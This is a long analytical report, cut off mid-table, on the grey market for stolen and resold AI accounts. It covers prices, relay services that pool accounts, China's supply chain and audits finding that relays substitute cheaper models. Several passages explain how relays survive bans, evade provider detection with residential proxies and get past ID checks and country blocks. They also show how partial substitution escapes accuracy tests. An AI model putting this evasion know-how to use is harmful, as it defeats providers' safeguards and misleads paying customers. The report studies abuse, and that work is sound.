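Sales of 14,000 accounts would have brought in between $98,000 (at $7 each) and $840,000 (at $60 each) in the second quarter. We can use the sales that eSentire's seller claimed to narrow this range a little. If Kasada's customers bought shared Plus and shared Pro accounts in the same proportion and at the same prices, they spent between about $157,000 (if all chose the shortest period) and $571,000 (if all chose the longest). This estimate is rough because it extends one person's unconfirmed sales to a whole market.

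The prices are more reliable. Kasada's range almost exactly matches the span from eSentire's cheapest ChatGPT offer, $6.99 for a month of shared Plus, to $59.99 for three months of shared Pro. Prices apparently held steady from December into the spring, unless both companies were watching the same seller. eSentire also found sellers charging $80 and $120 for a month of Pro on a private account. Those prices are above Kasada's range, so the buyers in Kasada's data probably bought mostly shared or cheaper plans.

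AI accounts were expensive by the standards of these marketplaces. RH-ISAC gives sales and revenue for four industries in the first quarter:

| Type of account | Sales | Revenue | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 145,317 | $361,646 | $2.49 |
| Fast food | 60,627 | $113,929 | $1.88 |
| Airlines | 24,264 | $280,101 | $11.54 |
| Hotels and other accommodation | 22,283 | $152,816 | $6.86 |
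| All four | 252,491 | $908,492 | $3.60 |

The cheapest AI account cost about as much as an average hotel account and nearly three times as much as an average retail one. A thief with a hotel login may be able to spend the owner's points, but an AI login offers only the use of the service and whatever the owner has typed into it. Buyers still paid $7 or more, which suggests that they valued using the service itself.

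### Kasada's other totals

The web page for Kasada's *Q1 2026 Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) displays three figures together: the 640-fold increase, more than 564,000 stolen accounts traded, and $1.2 million in revenue. The second and third are almost certainly not about AI accounts, although readers could easily assume they are because all three appear together.

Kasada tracks nine industries, and the four in the table account for about 252,500 sales and $908,000. The totals of 564,000 sales and $1.2 million probably cover all nine. That leaves about 311,500 accounts for the other five industries, fewer than the 346,000 AI accounts that 3,845 a day would give for the quarter. At even $7 each, those AI accounts would have cost $2.4 million, twice the total for all nine industries. Either Kasada counted AI accounts separately, or the quarter's average was not 3,845 a day, or first-quarter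 prices were far below $7.

In the same quarter, Kasada also reported 13.2 million sales, worth $24.6 million, across all types of accounts whose listings were tagged "verified", "KYC" or "2FA". KYC stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks and some other businesses must make, and 2FA means a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. Kasada gives PayPal accounts as one example but does not say how many of the 13.2 million sales were for AI services.

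One type of account outsold all stolen accounts by 23 to 1, which is odd. The most likely explanation is that "stolen" covers only accounts taken from customers in the nine industries, while the tagged sales include accounts that sellers opened themselves, some of them with services that defeat identity checks. The average tagged account sold for $1.86, less than the $2.13 average for stolen ones, so RH-ISAC's statement that the money has moved "up-market" to verified accounts may be true of total revenue but not of the price per account.

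A comparison with 2025 raises a further doubt. Kasada's *Q4 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* puts sales of all accounts in 2025 at about 13 million, worth $151 million. If Kasada counted the same way in 2026, more verified accounts were sold in three months than accounts of every kind in all of 2025, for a sixth of the money.

The figures for the four industries in the table changed much less. RH-ISAC's percentage changes imply that the industries' combined sales fell by about 6 per cent from the last quarter of 2025 and their revenue by about 23 per cent. Kasada therefore probably changed its definitions around the new year, or started watching shops that sell very cheap accounts in bulk. Either change could also have helped raise its count of AI accounts from six a day to 3,845.

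The second-quarter update reports 11.7 million stolen accounts for sale from about 6,000 sellers, or about 1,900 per seller. The total includes accounts of every kind that were on offer, whether or not they sold.

Kasada has since published a report on the third quarter. According to its public summary, a group of criminal marketplaces collapsed, but the listings that Kasada tracks still rose by 52 per cent as sellers set up elsewhere. The summary has no figure for AI accounts. The rise in listings is also weak evidence of higher sales, because a seller who moves to a new marketplace, or to two for safety, has to list the same stock again.

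### Are AI accounts a standard good?

Flare called AI accounts a commodity in March, and by September the payments publication PYMNTS had used the same word in *AI Access Becomes New Commodity for Cybercriminals* (2026). In the first half of 2026, short ChatGPT subscriptions came close to meeting the five-part test set out earlier, which covers interchangeable units, posted prices, bulk supply, guarantees and sale alongside other tools. The evidence for other kinds of AI access is much weaker.

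Flare's posts show that AI accounts are sold alongside other tools. They provide less evidence of posted prices, and eSentire had to ask a seller for some of the prices on its list. Shops for older kinds of account are more open. One in DomainTools' survey sells TikTok accounts wholesale at 23.30 yuan (about $3.20) each. Another offers a prepaid wallet, a purchase history, and instructions for connecting customers' own software to the shop. Some AI accounts presumably sell through similar shops, since Kasada could hardly have counted sales agreed in private messages.

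ChatGPT accounts are interchangeable only within each type of offer. A buyer has little reason to care which seller supplies a month of shared Plus, but shared, private and upgraded accounts are different products at very different prices. Stolen accounts also vary in what they contain. Kasada examined about 77 settings files that criminals use to test logins, and the most elaborate collected 24 details from each account to estimate its resale value. API keys vary even more, because a key's value depends on its spending cap and on which models it can access.

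Even at the lower second-quarter rate, enough ChatGPT accounts were sold to supply a bulk buyer. Customers bought about 145 a day on average, so an order for a hundred would have equaled about two-thirds of a day's sales. A hundred accounts for other AI services would have equaled eleven days' combined sales for all of those services.

The best evidence on guarantees comes from Google's threat intelligence group. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, discussed the trade with the *Financial Times*, and 龙's Chinese summary of the interview, *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* ("Hackers Set Their Sights on AI's 'Gold Mine'"), adds details from the group's research. Sellers offered access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, which would cut a $200 monthly plan to $6. Some sellers promised free replacements because providers look for abuse and ban accounts.

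That promise goes further than the one-month warranty on eSentire's list, and it suggests that bans had become common enough for sellers to compete on how they handle them. But sellers can advertise a promise without keeping it, and finding out how many keep this one would require test purchases like those Thomas and colleagues made.

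## Spring and summer 2026, services that pool accounts and resell their use

When a seller replaces a banned account, the customer has no access until the replacement arrives. By the spring of 2026, many sellers avoided this problem by keeping the accounts in a pool and selling access through relay services, instead of handing the accounts over. These services were much like the $30 proxy that Sysdig had found a year earlier.

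Selling use rather than logins has other advantages for the seller. A customer with a login can share it, change the password or get the account banned on the first day. With a pooled account, the seller keeps control, can serve several people who each use a little of it, and can charge them by the token.

Pooling also makes different kinds of accounts interchangeable. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper whose authors went to this market for cheap access to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, describes how relay software turns each account into "a fungible unit of supply". A relay's tokens are closer to a standard good than ChatGPT logins are, because the customer never learns whether they came from a shared subscription, a free trial or an account paid for with a stolen card. But they are a standard good only if the relay is honest, since it can substitute a cheaper model without telling the customer.

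### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai asks a coding assistant to find a bug. The programmer has already bought credit from a relay service, received a key that the relay issued, and set the assistant to contact the relay instead of Anthropic. The request then travels as follows:

1. The assistant sends the question, the relevant program code and the customer's key to the relay's server, which is outside China.
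2. The relay's software checks the key and the customer's balance, then picks an account in the pool that still has some of its allowance left.
3. It replaces the customer's key with that account's credentials and forwards the request to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic checks the credentials, runs the model, charges the tokens to the pooled account and returns the answer to the relay.
5. The relay passes the answer to the programmer and deducts the price from the balance.

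*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) gives the fullest public account of this arrangement. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, published it in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 May. Customers in China pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they need neither a foreign bank card nor a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location.

Anthropic sees an account and the relay's network address, and has no direct way to learn who asked the question or from where. The relay's operator can read everything that passes through the relay, and can keep or sell the programmer's code.

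Providers design subscriptions for people typing into an app, but coding assistants expect an API, so a relay that pools subscriptions has to translate between the two. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 513 open-source projects do this with free accounts, tracing 1,588 routes from the projects to AI services. On half of these routes, the software had to rebuild the prompt or the earlier conversation into a form the service would accept. On 210, it converted ordinary text into imitations of the structured commands that assistants use to run other programs.

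### Why a pool survives bans

If a provider banned 5 per cent of resold accounts every day, at random, somebody who bought a single login would have about a one-in-five chance of still having it after 30 days. A relay with 200 accounts would lose about ten on the first day, but its software would send the next request to one of the other 190, and the customers might notice nothing. The operator would buy ten new accounts every morning and add the cost to the price.

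These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a relay can stay in business despite frequent bans if replacement accounts are cheap enough.

Real pools can be far bigger. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Qian. A large pool also keeps the use of each account modest. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Anthropic's totals for three Chinese AI companies that it accused of copying Claude's abilities: 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in a few weeks.

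Relays often use several providers and cloud suppliers at once, so the service can continue if one of them cracks down. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, adds that this mixture of traffic makes malicious use harder to detect.

Shutting down an operator may not achieve much either. Qian argues that account suppliers and people who want Claude would remain, and that somebody could set up a new relay within hours.

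The argument is weaker if a provider can recognise the relay, because every account that connects from the relay's address becomes a suspect and the provider could ban most of the pool at once. Relay operators can reduce this risk with residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections. But proxies add to their costs, and a provider may still recognise the accounts by how the software behaves.

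Switching accounts also costs the customer money. A coding assistant resends much of the conversation with each request, and providers charge far less for text that they have recently processed for the same account. If the relay moves the customer to another account, the provider charges full price for the whole conversation again. An operator can avoid this by keeping each customer on one account for longer, but then that account's use looks heavier.

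### The supply chain in China

Chinese developers call a relay service a transfer station (中转站). Most people in the business handle only one or two of the steps needed to supply it, according to Qian, and most never deal directly with the rest of the chain. Combined with the description of wholesalers in *Feyospace-v1*, Qian's account gives roughly this chain:

| Participant | What they sell | Who buys it |
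|---|---|---|
| Phone-number and card sellers | Foreign numbers for sign-up checks, and ways to pay providers from inside China | Account farms |
| Account farms | Accounts opened in bulk or acquired from other people | Wholesalers and large relays |
| Wholesalers and agents | Batches of accounts, at prices that change constantly | Small relays, and one another |
| Relay services | Metered use of pooled accounts | Programmers, companies, app makers and storefronts |
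| Storefronts | Small packages of a relay's credit | Individuals, on shopping sites such as Taobao |

Some specialists reverse-engineer Anthropic's software to find out how it recognises users, and warn others when its checks change. Other suppliers help people get past identity checks by providing forged documents or paying real people to show their faces.

The usual price that Qian found was one yuan for each dollar's worth of tokens at Anthropic's official prices. A yuan was worth about 14 US cents, so this was a discount of about 86 per cent. Some of it could come from four practices that involve no stolen cards:

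- An operator can open many accounts to collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives each new API customer. At 14 cents on the dollar, that credit brings in 70 cents, so the account and its phone number have to cost less than that.
- An operator can buy other people's unused allowances. These can be very cheap, since they would otherwise go to waste.
- An operator can get a corporate or educational discount and resell the access. This pays only if the discount is above 86 per cent, which would be unusually generous, or if the resale price is higher.
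- An operator can divide a $200 monthly Claude Max plan among several customers. The plan has to supply more than $1,400 worth of tokens a month before it makes a profit.

The divided plan is probably the most useful of the four. A subscription costs much less than the same use bought by the token, and most people leave much of their allowance unused. A relay can sell access during the hours when a single owner would be asleep.

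Accounts paid for with stolen cards cost the operator even less, almost nothing. Qian could not establish what share of the supply comes from these accounts. Several Chinese developers also said that operators set low prices to attract customers and made their real profit by selling the customers' prompts, but nobody has verified this.

*An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes other sources of access. An operator may pay for an account, use it, and then ask the bank to reverse the payment. Others use prepaid cards with a fixed limit, presumably so that the provider cannot charge more than that. Relays also send customers' requests to companies' support chatbots, which may answer questions on any subject if nobody has restricted them. Hou and colleagues mention a project that used the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot to power coding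 assistants.

Lenhard found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan, or slightly less than two US cents, for each dollar of credit, a discount of about 98 per cent compared with the usual 86. At that price, it is quite likely that the operator had stolen the access, counted credit in its own unit, or did not intend to supply the real Claude. Lenhard describes the package as about $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which cannot be right, because a customer would then be paying nearly eight times the official price.

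The market has many of the supporting services of an ordinary online trade, including sites that compare relays' prices and affiliate programmes that pay people for bringing in customers. One directory of relays holds a daily lottery for API keys and picks the winners using data from the latest Bitcoin block, so entrants can check that the draw wasn't rigged. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month. Visits don't measure the number of customers, because one person may visit many times, while a customer whose software is already connected may visit only to buy more credit.

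There is less evidence for the details of this chain than the number of articles about it suggests. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out that Qian's account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Lenhard's main source was a thread on a Chinese forum, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other models. This detail has been widely repeated, but it comes from one occupant of the building. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) states it as fact and links to The Information's article.

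### More than 80,000 relays

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, provides a better check on the scale. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later raised the total to more than 80,000. The researchers had kept searching after the first count, so the increase does not mean that the market grew sevenfold.

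Of the first 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran the same free program and 1,353 ran an older one by the same developer. The current version manages customers, bills each of them separately and converts subscriptions into API access. Its public page lists 26 commercial sponsors:

- 15 sell access to AI models through relays
- seven sell residential proxies
- two sell AI accounts
- one delivers web traffic for relays
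- one resells image and video generation

This sponsorship is good evidence for the division of labour that Qian describes, because companies that sell accounts and proxies would have little reason to sponsor the software unless its users were likely customers.

But not all 80,000 relays are businesses. Anyone can install the program, and Qian says some developers run their own relay so that no stranger can read their prompts. A group of friends who share a subscription might run one too.

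Team Cymru's traffic figures also suggest that many relays are small. In one cluster of 304 relays on rented American servers, the researchers saw connections from just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong over eight days. That is about 13 addresses per relay, although many people can share an address and the cluster may not be typical.

The customers in this cluster uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. The 17 relays that sent requests directly to Anthropic uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thinks this could be a sign of large-scale automated querying, perhaps to train a competing model, but its researchers could not read the requests. Ordinary programming could also explain the ratio, since a coding assistant may send thousands of lines and get back a change to one. Somebody copying a model would mainly want long answers, so the ratio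 is rather weak evidence of copying.

Hosting companies would find it hard to remove the relays, because the first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks and no company hosted more than about 11 per cent of them.

Using the software does not prove wrongdoing either. Eleven of 17 unofficial services in an academic audit ran on one of two other free programs, according to the security company SOCRadar. Willison calls both programs legitimate products, and a company with several API keys of its own might well use one to spread work across those keys.

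Hou and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the 513 projects they studied dated from 2026. Some older projects have probably disappeared, so this may overstate the growth, but interest has clearly risen. Only 304 of the 1,588 routes, or 19 per cent, could choose between accounts or rotate them, so most of the projects were not obviously built for large pools.

### Country blocks and the demand for relays

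Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China. Its sign-up process asks for a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary abroad. On 5 September, Anthropic barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. In April 2026, it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie.

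OpenAI also blocks access from China and warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API there, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). China itself requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, so a relay is technically illegal there even if it pays for all its accounts. Qian says that small relays usually go unpunished and that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business.

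The people who want access include students, professors, hobbyists and employees of technology companies. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers at several companies preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. *Real Money, Fake Models* says that many papers at the major AI conferences come from places where the leading models are not available, and that official API prices, which providers set with companies in mind, can be too high for a student.

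Some of this demand may appear in official figures as use from other countries. Qian reached Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection, and notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. But Singapore is rich and has many technology companies, so it might have ranked near the top anyway.

Country blocks explain why people buy from relays, but not why relays charge much less than Anthropic. A block normally raises prices, because smugglers charge for their trouble. Relays must therefore have found a cheap supply, and their prices should also appeal to people who could legally buy from Anthropic.

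Low prices also put relays in competition with Chinese AI companies. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the most reputable relays charged $7.50 per million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.8, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, cost $4.20. The post argues that grey-market relays help keep Chinese models cheap. This is plausible, but competition among the Chinese companies could also keep prices low, and these two prices don't show how much each kind of competition contributes.

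Lifting the country blocks would therefore probably reduce demand for the resellers without ending it. Some customers would pay full price for a reliable service that does not sell their prompts, but those who came for the discount would stay with the resellers.

### Hackers who run their own pools

Some large users do not need a commercial relay. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described two China-linked hacking groups, UNC6201 and UNC5673, that were using or trying to use similar tools themselves. Google uses "UNC" for a cluster of activity that it has not yet matched to a known group.

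| Function | What the tools do | What Google observed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic registration | Open a premium account, get past the puzzle and text-message checks, and cancel the plan at once | UNC6201 tried to use a free script that is said to do this |
| Pooling | Put several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection | UNC5673 used two free programs for this |
| Masking | Give each account a separate browser identity, so that one computer looks like many | Hackers in general use such browsers; Google does not connect them with either group |

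Cancelling immediately presumably prevents a second charge while keeping the account open until the trial or paid month ends. Google describes only an attempt by UNC6201, so we do not know whether the group obtained any accounts this way.

The evidence on UNC5673 is stronger. The group has attacked governments, mainly in South and Southeast Asia. Its pooling programs included the older of the two that Team Cymru later found on relay servers. When a provider detects this software, the user may therefore be a student, a reseller or a group of hackers.

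A group like UNC5673 also has a good reason to run its own pool, because the operator of a commercial relay could read its requests, which might name its targets.

### What a $100 credit is worth

Poison Claude is an English-language service that Okta studied in the summer of 2026. It sells access to several versions of Claude for 5 to 15 per cent of the official price, depending on the model, and takes payment in cryptocurrency. Its operators say on their website that they pool accounts with free credit, such as AWS's $100 credit, and route customers' requests through them.

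When customers use up a $100 credit, Poison Claude receives $5 to $15. The account has to cost less than that, including whatever the operators spend on running the service. The extra $100 that AWS offers for certain tasks would double the income, while an early ban would reduce it:

| Credit used before the account closes | Income at 5% of list price | Income at 15% of list price |
|---|---|---|
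| $50 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| $100 | $5 | $15 |
| $200 | $10 | $30 |

The shop in DomainTools' survey charged $30 for its cheapest AWS account. At that price, Poison Claude would lose money on every account with only the basic credit, and would barely break even on one with the full $200, even if customers used all of it on the models with the smallest discount. Poison Claude must therefore have a much cheaper supplier, open accounts itself, or use accounts with more than $200 in credit. Okta thinks the accounts probably come from fraudulent registration.

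A mistake by the operators exposed a page that listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta does not explain what "active" means. It may mean accounts that the operators had not closed, because 99 per cent is an implausibly high share for people who had used the service recently.

The business needs a steady supply of accounts even at this size. Okta gives no figures for actual use, but as an illustration, if each active user consumed $100 worth of tokens a month at official prices, Poison Claude would use up 872 basic credits a month, or 29 a day. Its monthly income would be between $4,360 and $13,080 before paying for accounts. One heavy user of a coding assistant could easily use several credits in a month.

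Poison Claude also sells flat monthly plans that limit the number of prompts but not the number of tokens. This is risky for the operators because a prompt can contain anything from a short question to a whole program. They need enough customers who send short prompts to cover the cost of those who send long ones.

Ecomagent, another service in Okta's study, says it can sell cheap access to Claude because it has startup credits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credit, and Anthropic offers startups between $25,000 and $100,000. Google's maximum credit is worth the same as 3,500 of AWS's basic credits, and would bring in between $17,500 and $52,500 if resold at Poison Claude's prices.

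The evidence only partly confirms Ecomagent's claim. An example in its documentation contained an identifier typical of answers from Google's cloud service, but Okta found no such identifier when it tested Ecomagent. Ecomagent may have changed suppliers or removed the identifier. It had fewer than 1,000 users.

Kirk writes that criminals use "armies of bots" to register fake accounts and pool these credits. That makes sense for the small credits that any new customer can claim. Startups have to apply for the large ones, so a reseller would need a convincing application or a real startup with unused credit.

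As an example of automated registration, Okta also examined sign-ups at an AI video company with a free trial. It counted more than 105,000 attempts from 251 network addresses, or about 420 per address. Many of the attempts used disposable email addresses. The network addresses were largely from Lebanon, Indonesia and Thailand.

Okta's two reports give different periods for these attempts. The study gives 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, which would be about 93 attempts a day. Kirk, writing in September, gives one month in 2026, or about 3,500 a day. The study's "2023" is probably a misprint for "2026", which would make its period exactly one month.

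Okta does not report how many of these attempts succeeded. The targeted company sells video generation, so its trial accounts could not have supplied Claude to a relay.

Okta also thinks it is highly probable that people in China were bypassing regional restrictions, because the most common email service among the sign-ups was China's qq.com and some of the leading VPN services were popular in China. This is reasonable evidence of Chinese users but weaker evidence of Chinese bots, since people who run bots can choose any email service.

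### Theft, fraud and broken terms

It is tempting to call all of this theft, but the sources of a relay's access differ a good deal in who gets hurt. The following is a rough division, and the law varies between countries:

| Source of the access | Category | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen password, session token or API key | Theft | The owner, or the provider if it cancels the bill |
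| A plan bought with a stolen card, or a payment the buyer dishonestly reverses | Fraud | The cardholder, the bank or the provider |
| Free credits claimed under many false names | Usually fraud | The provider or cloud supplier |
| Resold startup credit | Fraud if the applicant lied to get it, otherwise a breach of terms | The provider or cloud supplier |
| A company's support chatbot, used for unrelated work | At least a breach of terms | The company |
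| A shared subscription or a resold allowance | A breach of terms | The provider, which has to supply more use than it planned for |
| A fully paid account used from a blocked country | A breach of terms | Nobody directly |

Hou and colleagues read the terms of 62 AI services and found that 58 prohibited at least one of the practices they studied. Fifty restricted the resale or redistribution of access, and 48 restricted account sharing. Only 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims on free allowances. At the other 27, opening a second free account might not break any rule.

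Customers may not know that they are breaking the terms. Kirk notes that many of these services have professional-looking websites, and a buyer who receives an API key and a monthly bill could easily mistake the service for an authorised reseller.

Nobody has measured how much of the supply falls into each category. Team Cymru thinks that the account sellers who sponsor the relay software exploit promotional offers and "possibly" use stolen credentials, but there is little other evidence. A customer's request may go through a shared subscription, and another sent a minute later may go through a stolen key. Even the operator may not know which was which, because wholesalers mix accounts from every source before reselling them.

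## 2026, what buyers receive

Somebody who buys a ChatGPT login can log in and see which plan the account has, and OpenAI itself runs the model. A relay's customer gets only an answer, a model name and a token count, and the relay's operator can change all three. Two groups of researchers have bought access from relays to find out how often customers receive what the relays advertise.

### Eight models from three services

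The first results came out in March 2026 in the paper *Real Money, Fake Models*. Researchers searched the code published with academic papers for the addresses of unofficial services that resell AI models. They found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three of the more popular services in depth. They requested the same eight models from each, 24 offers in total, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs.

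To identify the model behind each offer, they used a program called LLMmap, which works like this:

1. The tester puts a fixed set of questions to many known models. The program turns each model's answers into a list of numbers, which work like coordinates on a map. Models that answer in similar ways end up close together.
2. The tester puts the same questions to the relay, and the program places its answers on the map.
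3. The program measures the distance from the relay's point to every known model.
4. The nearest model is the program's guess. If that is not the advertised model, the offer fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the map has only two coordinates. GPT-5 is at (1, 8), and GLM-4, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, is at (5, 3). A relay sells "GPT-5", but its answers are at (5, 5). The distance to GPT-5 is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the distance to GLM-4 is 2. GLM-4 is closer, so the program identifies it as the model and the offer fails.

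Real distances are never zero, because a model words its answers a little differently each time. In the test, even the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own reference point. The model that one relay offered as GPT-5 also matched GPT-5, at 16.2. For the other two relays, the nearest model was a version of GLM-4, at 20.9 and 23.5.

Eleven of the 24 offers, or 46 per cent, failed. In three more, the program named the right model but the distance was over 1.25 times the official one. The eleven failures differ a good deal:

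| Nearest match | Offers | What the relay advertised |
|---|---|---|
| A small free model from another company | 4 | GPT-5 (twice), GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat |
| The same company's model without its reasoning step | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner (twice) |
| An older version of the advertised model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
| A newer or larger model from the same company | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (twice), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini |

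The last row doesn't look like ordinary cheating, because a relay gains nothing by supplying GPT-5 to a buyer who ordered the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Either the program confused two closely related models, or the operators supplied whichever model they had. Without those four offers, the failure rate falls to seven in 24, or 29 per cent.

I also doubt that the versions matched to GLM-4 were actually GLM-4. The two suspicious versions of GPT-5 scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and a model as small as this GLM-4 could not come so close.

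The answers probably did not come from the ordinary GPT-5, but LLMmap can only choose from the models on its list, so it will match an unlisted model to the wrong one. The researchers also tested the program on six services they had set up themselves, and it was right 96 per cent of the time. That trial could not reveal this kind of mistake, because all the substitute models were on the list.

A second method avoids the problem by testing only whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. It cannot show which model gave the answers, or whether the operator had only changed a setting.

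### How far the answers fell short

The three services scored on average 2.6, 6.5 and 9.8 percentage points below the official APIs on mathematics and science questions. They scored 15 to 17 points below on medical and legal questions. Some individual gaps were far larger, and at one service Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower on the AIME.

The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The official version got 84 per cent right, while the resold versions got about 37 per cent. Yet all three services had passed the identity test for this model. The researchers suspect that the operators had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

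That seems too small a change to explain the result, because older models with no reasoning step score much higher than 37 per cent on these questions. The three services also scored within one point of each other, so they may have shared a supplier that cut answers short, or all three may have failed to pass on the same setting.

A casual user could easily miss a substitution. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model. On difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6 per cent and Qwen 42.9. The gap was wider on the AIME, a mathematics competition, where they scored 14.4 and 3.3 per cent.

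Across the 24 offers, the researchers found no link between price and lost accuracy, although so few offers from three sellers could only have revealed a strong one. The service with the apparent Qwen substitution charged 9 per cent above the official price, and another charged the full official price for a "GPT-5" that failed the test.

### Twenty relays in October 2026

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same, and one charged more. The researchers found the first seven by asking ChatGPT and three other chatbots for recommendations. They limited the other 13 to relays that had an English website, took a credit card or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15. This selection probably left out most of the Chinese transfer stations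 and the shops that take only cryptocurrency, so the results may not apply to the cheapest part of the market.

The researchers started with 96 questions and kept 25 for each model, choosing ones that the official version answered reliably and cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each relay every question five times and flagged relays whose accuracy differed clearly from the official API's. They did not try to name the model behind each relay.

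The first round of testing, from 2 to 9 October, flagged nine relays: seven of the ten cheap ones and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the result suggests a link with price but does not establish one. The worst relay answered 41 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, against 100 per cent for the official API. The questions were chosen to expose weaker models, so the accuracy gap would probably be smaller in everyday use.

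On 20 October, the researchers repeated the test on 19 of the relays. Six of the relays flagged in the first round failed again, three passed, and two others failed for the first time, so 11 of the 20 failed at least once. One of the new failures charged official prices and had matched the official Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The relay may have begun sending part of its traffic to an older model. A customer who tested it in early October and then bought a large credit could have paid before the problem appeared.

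A relay can pass the test and still substitute another model's answers. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced some of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a related model. Their test detected the substitution only 4 per cent of the time when a quarter of the answers were replaced, and 78 per cent of the time when half were.

Hidden instructions can make even the right model give wrong answers, so failing does not prove substitution either. In an early trial, Claude Opus got 20 of 40 questions right, but only six when the researchers told it to refuse any question it could not answer.

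### Forbidden tools and unexplained tokens

An AI model can call a tool, such as a web search or a command that edits a file, which the program using the model then runs. Wu and colleagues included a dummy tool in some requests and told the model not to use it. In the first round, four relays still returned a total of 30 calls to the tool, 24 of them from one relay. A fifth returned two web-search calls although the researchers had offered it no tools. The official APIs returned no such calls, and the relays returned none in the second round.

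These calls were harmless because the dummy tool did nothing and the researchers' software did not run it. A real coding assistant may be able to delete files, so it should check each call against the user's permissions before running it.

The researchers also checked for sabotage by asking for program code and set-up instructions. They screened 3,332 answers for malicious software, commands and links, and confirmed none. This is reassuring for simple requests, but it is weaker evidence about long sessions in which an assistant holds passwords and runs commands. An earlier study they cite found malicious edits in such sessions.

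Some relays also reported far more billable tokens than the official API. For one short question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,417. A fourth relay reported a similar surplus, and a fifth typically added about 59,500 tokens to each Claude question. Six relays let customers look up their balance automatically, and all six deducted exactly what their reported tokens should have cost, but nobody outside the relays could check the token counts.

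Only one relay both reported a large surplus and let the researchers check its balance, so it is the only one known to have charged for the extra tokens. At its prices, the extra tokens raised the input charge for the short question 17-fold, from about 0.005 cents to 0.09 cents. A programmer who sends 50,000 tokens at a time would hardly notice the increase. The owner of an app that sends millions of short questions would notice, and might not save money on each answer despite the discount on each token.

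Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added hidden text or changed the count. Hidden text seems more likely to me for at least four of them, because their surpluses were almost identical.

 

The extra tokens may come from a coding assistant's standard instructions. A relay that resells subscriptions may have to disguise each request as one from the provider's own assistant and include those long instructions. That would explain the extra tokens and some of the stray tool calls. It might also explain some of the wrong answers, since all five relays with large token surpluses failed the accuracy test in both rounds. Their customers may have been getting the real model, but with the assistant's instructions added to their requests.

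### Why a relay can read every prompt

Encryption protects a message only between the two ends of a connection. A relay's customer has one encrypted connection to the relay, and the relay has another to the provider. The relay has to decrypt each request to replace the customer's key, so its software briefly holds both the prompt and the answer as plain text. Researchers have designed relays that do this inside sealed hardware the operator cannot see into, but the operator would have to choose to install one.

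An operator who keeps the text could search it for passwords, sell any company source code it contains, or sell the questions and answers to another company training its own model. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Long coding sessions are especially useful for this because they show how a good model works through a real problem.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how this could be profitable. A relay sells a dollar's worth of Claude tokens for 14 cents, the usual price in Qian's account, but pays 15 cents for the access, so it loses a cent. If it then sells the saved conversations for 3 cents, it makes 2 cents overall. Whoever buys the conversations avoids paying a dollar to generate the same answers through the official API, and doesn't have to think of the questions. The relay can sell the same text again to other buyers at almost no cost.

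The evidence that operators actually do this is thin:

| Claim | Evidence |
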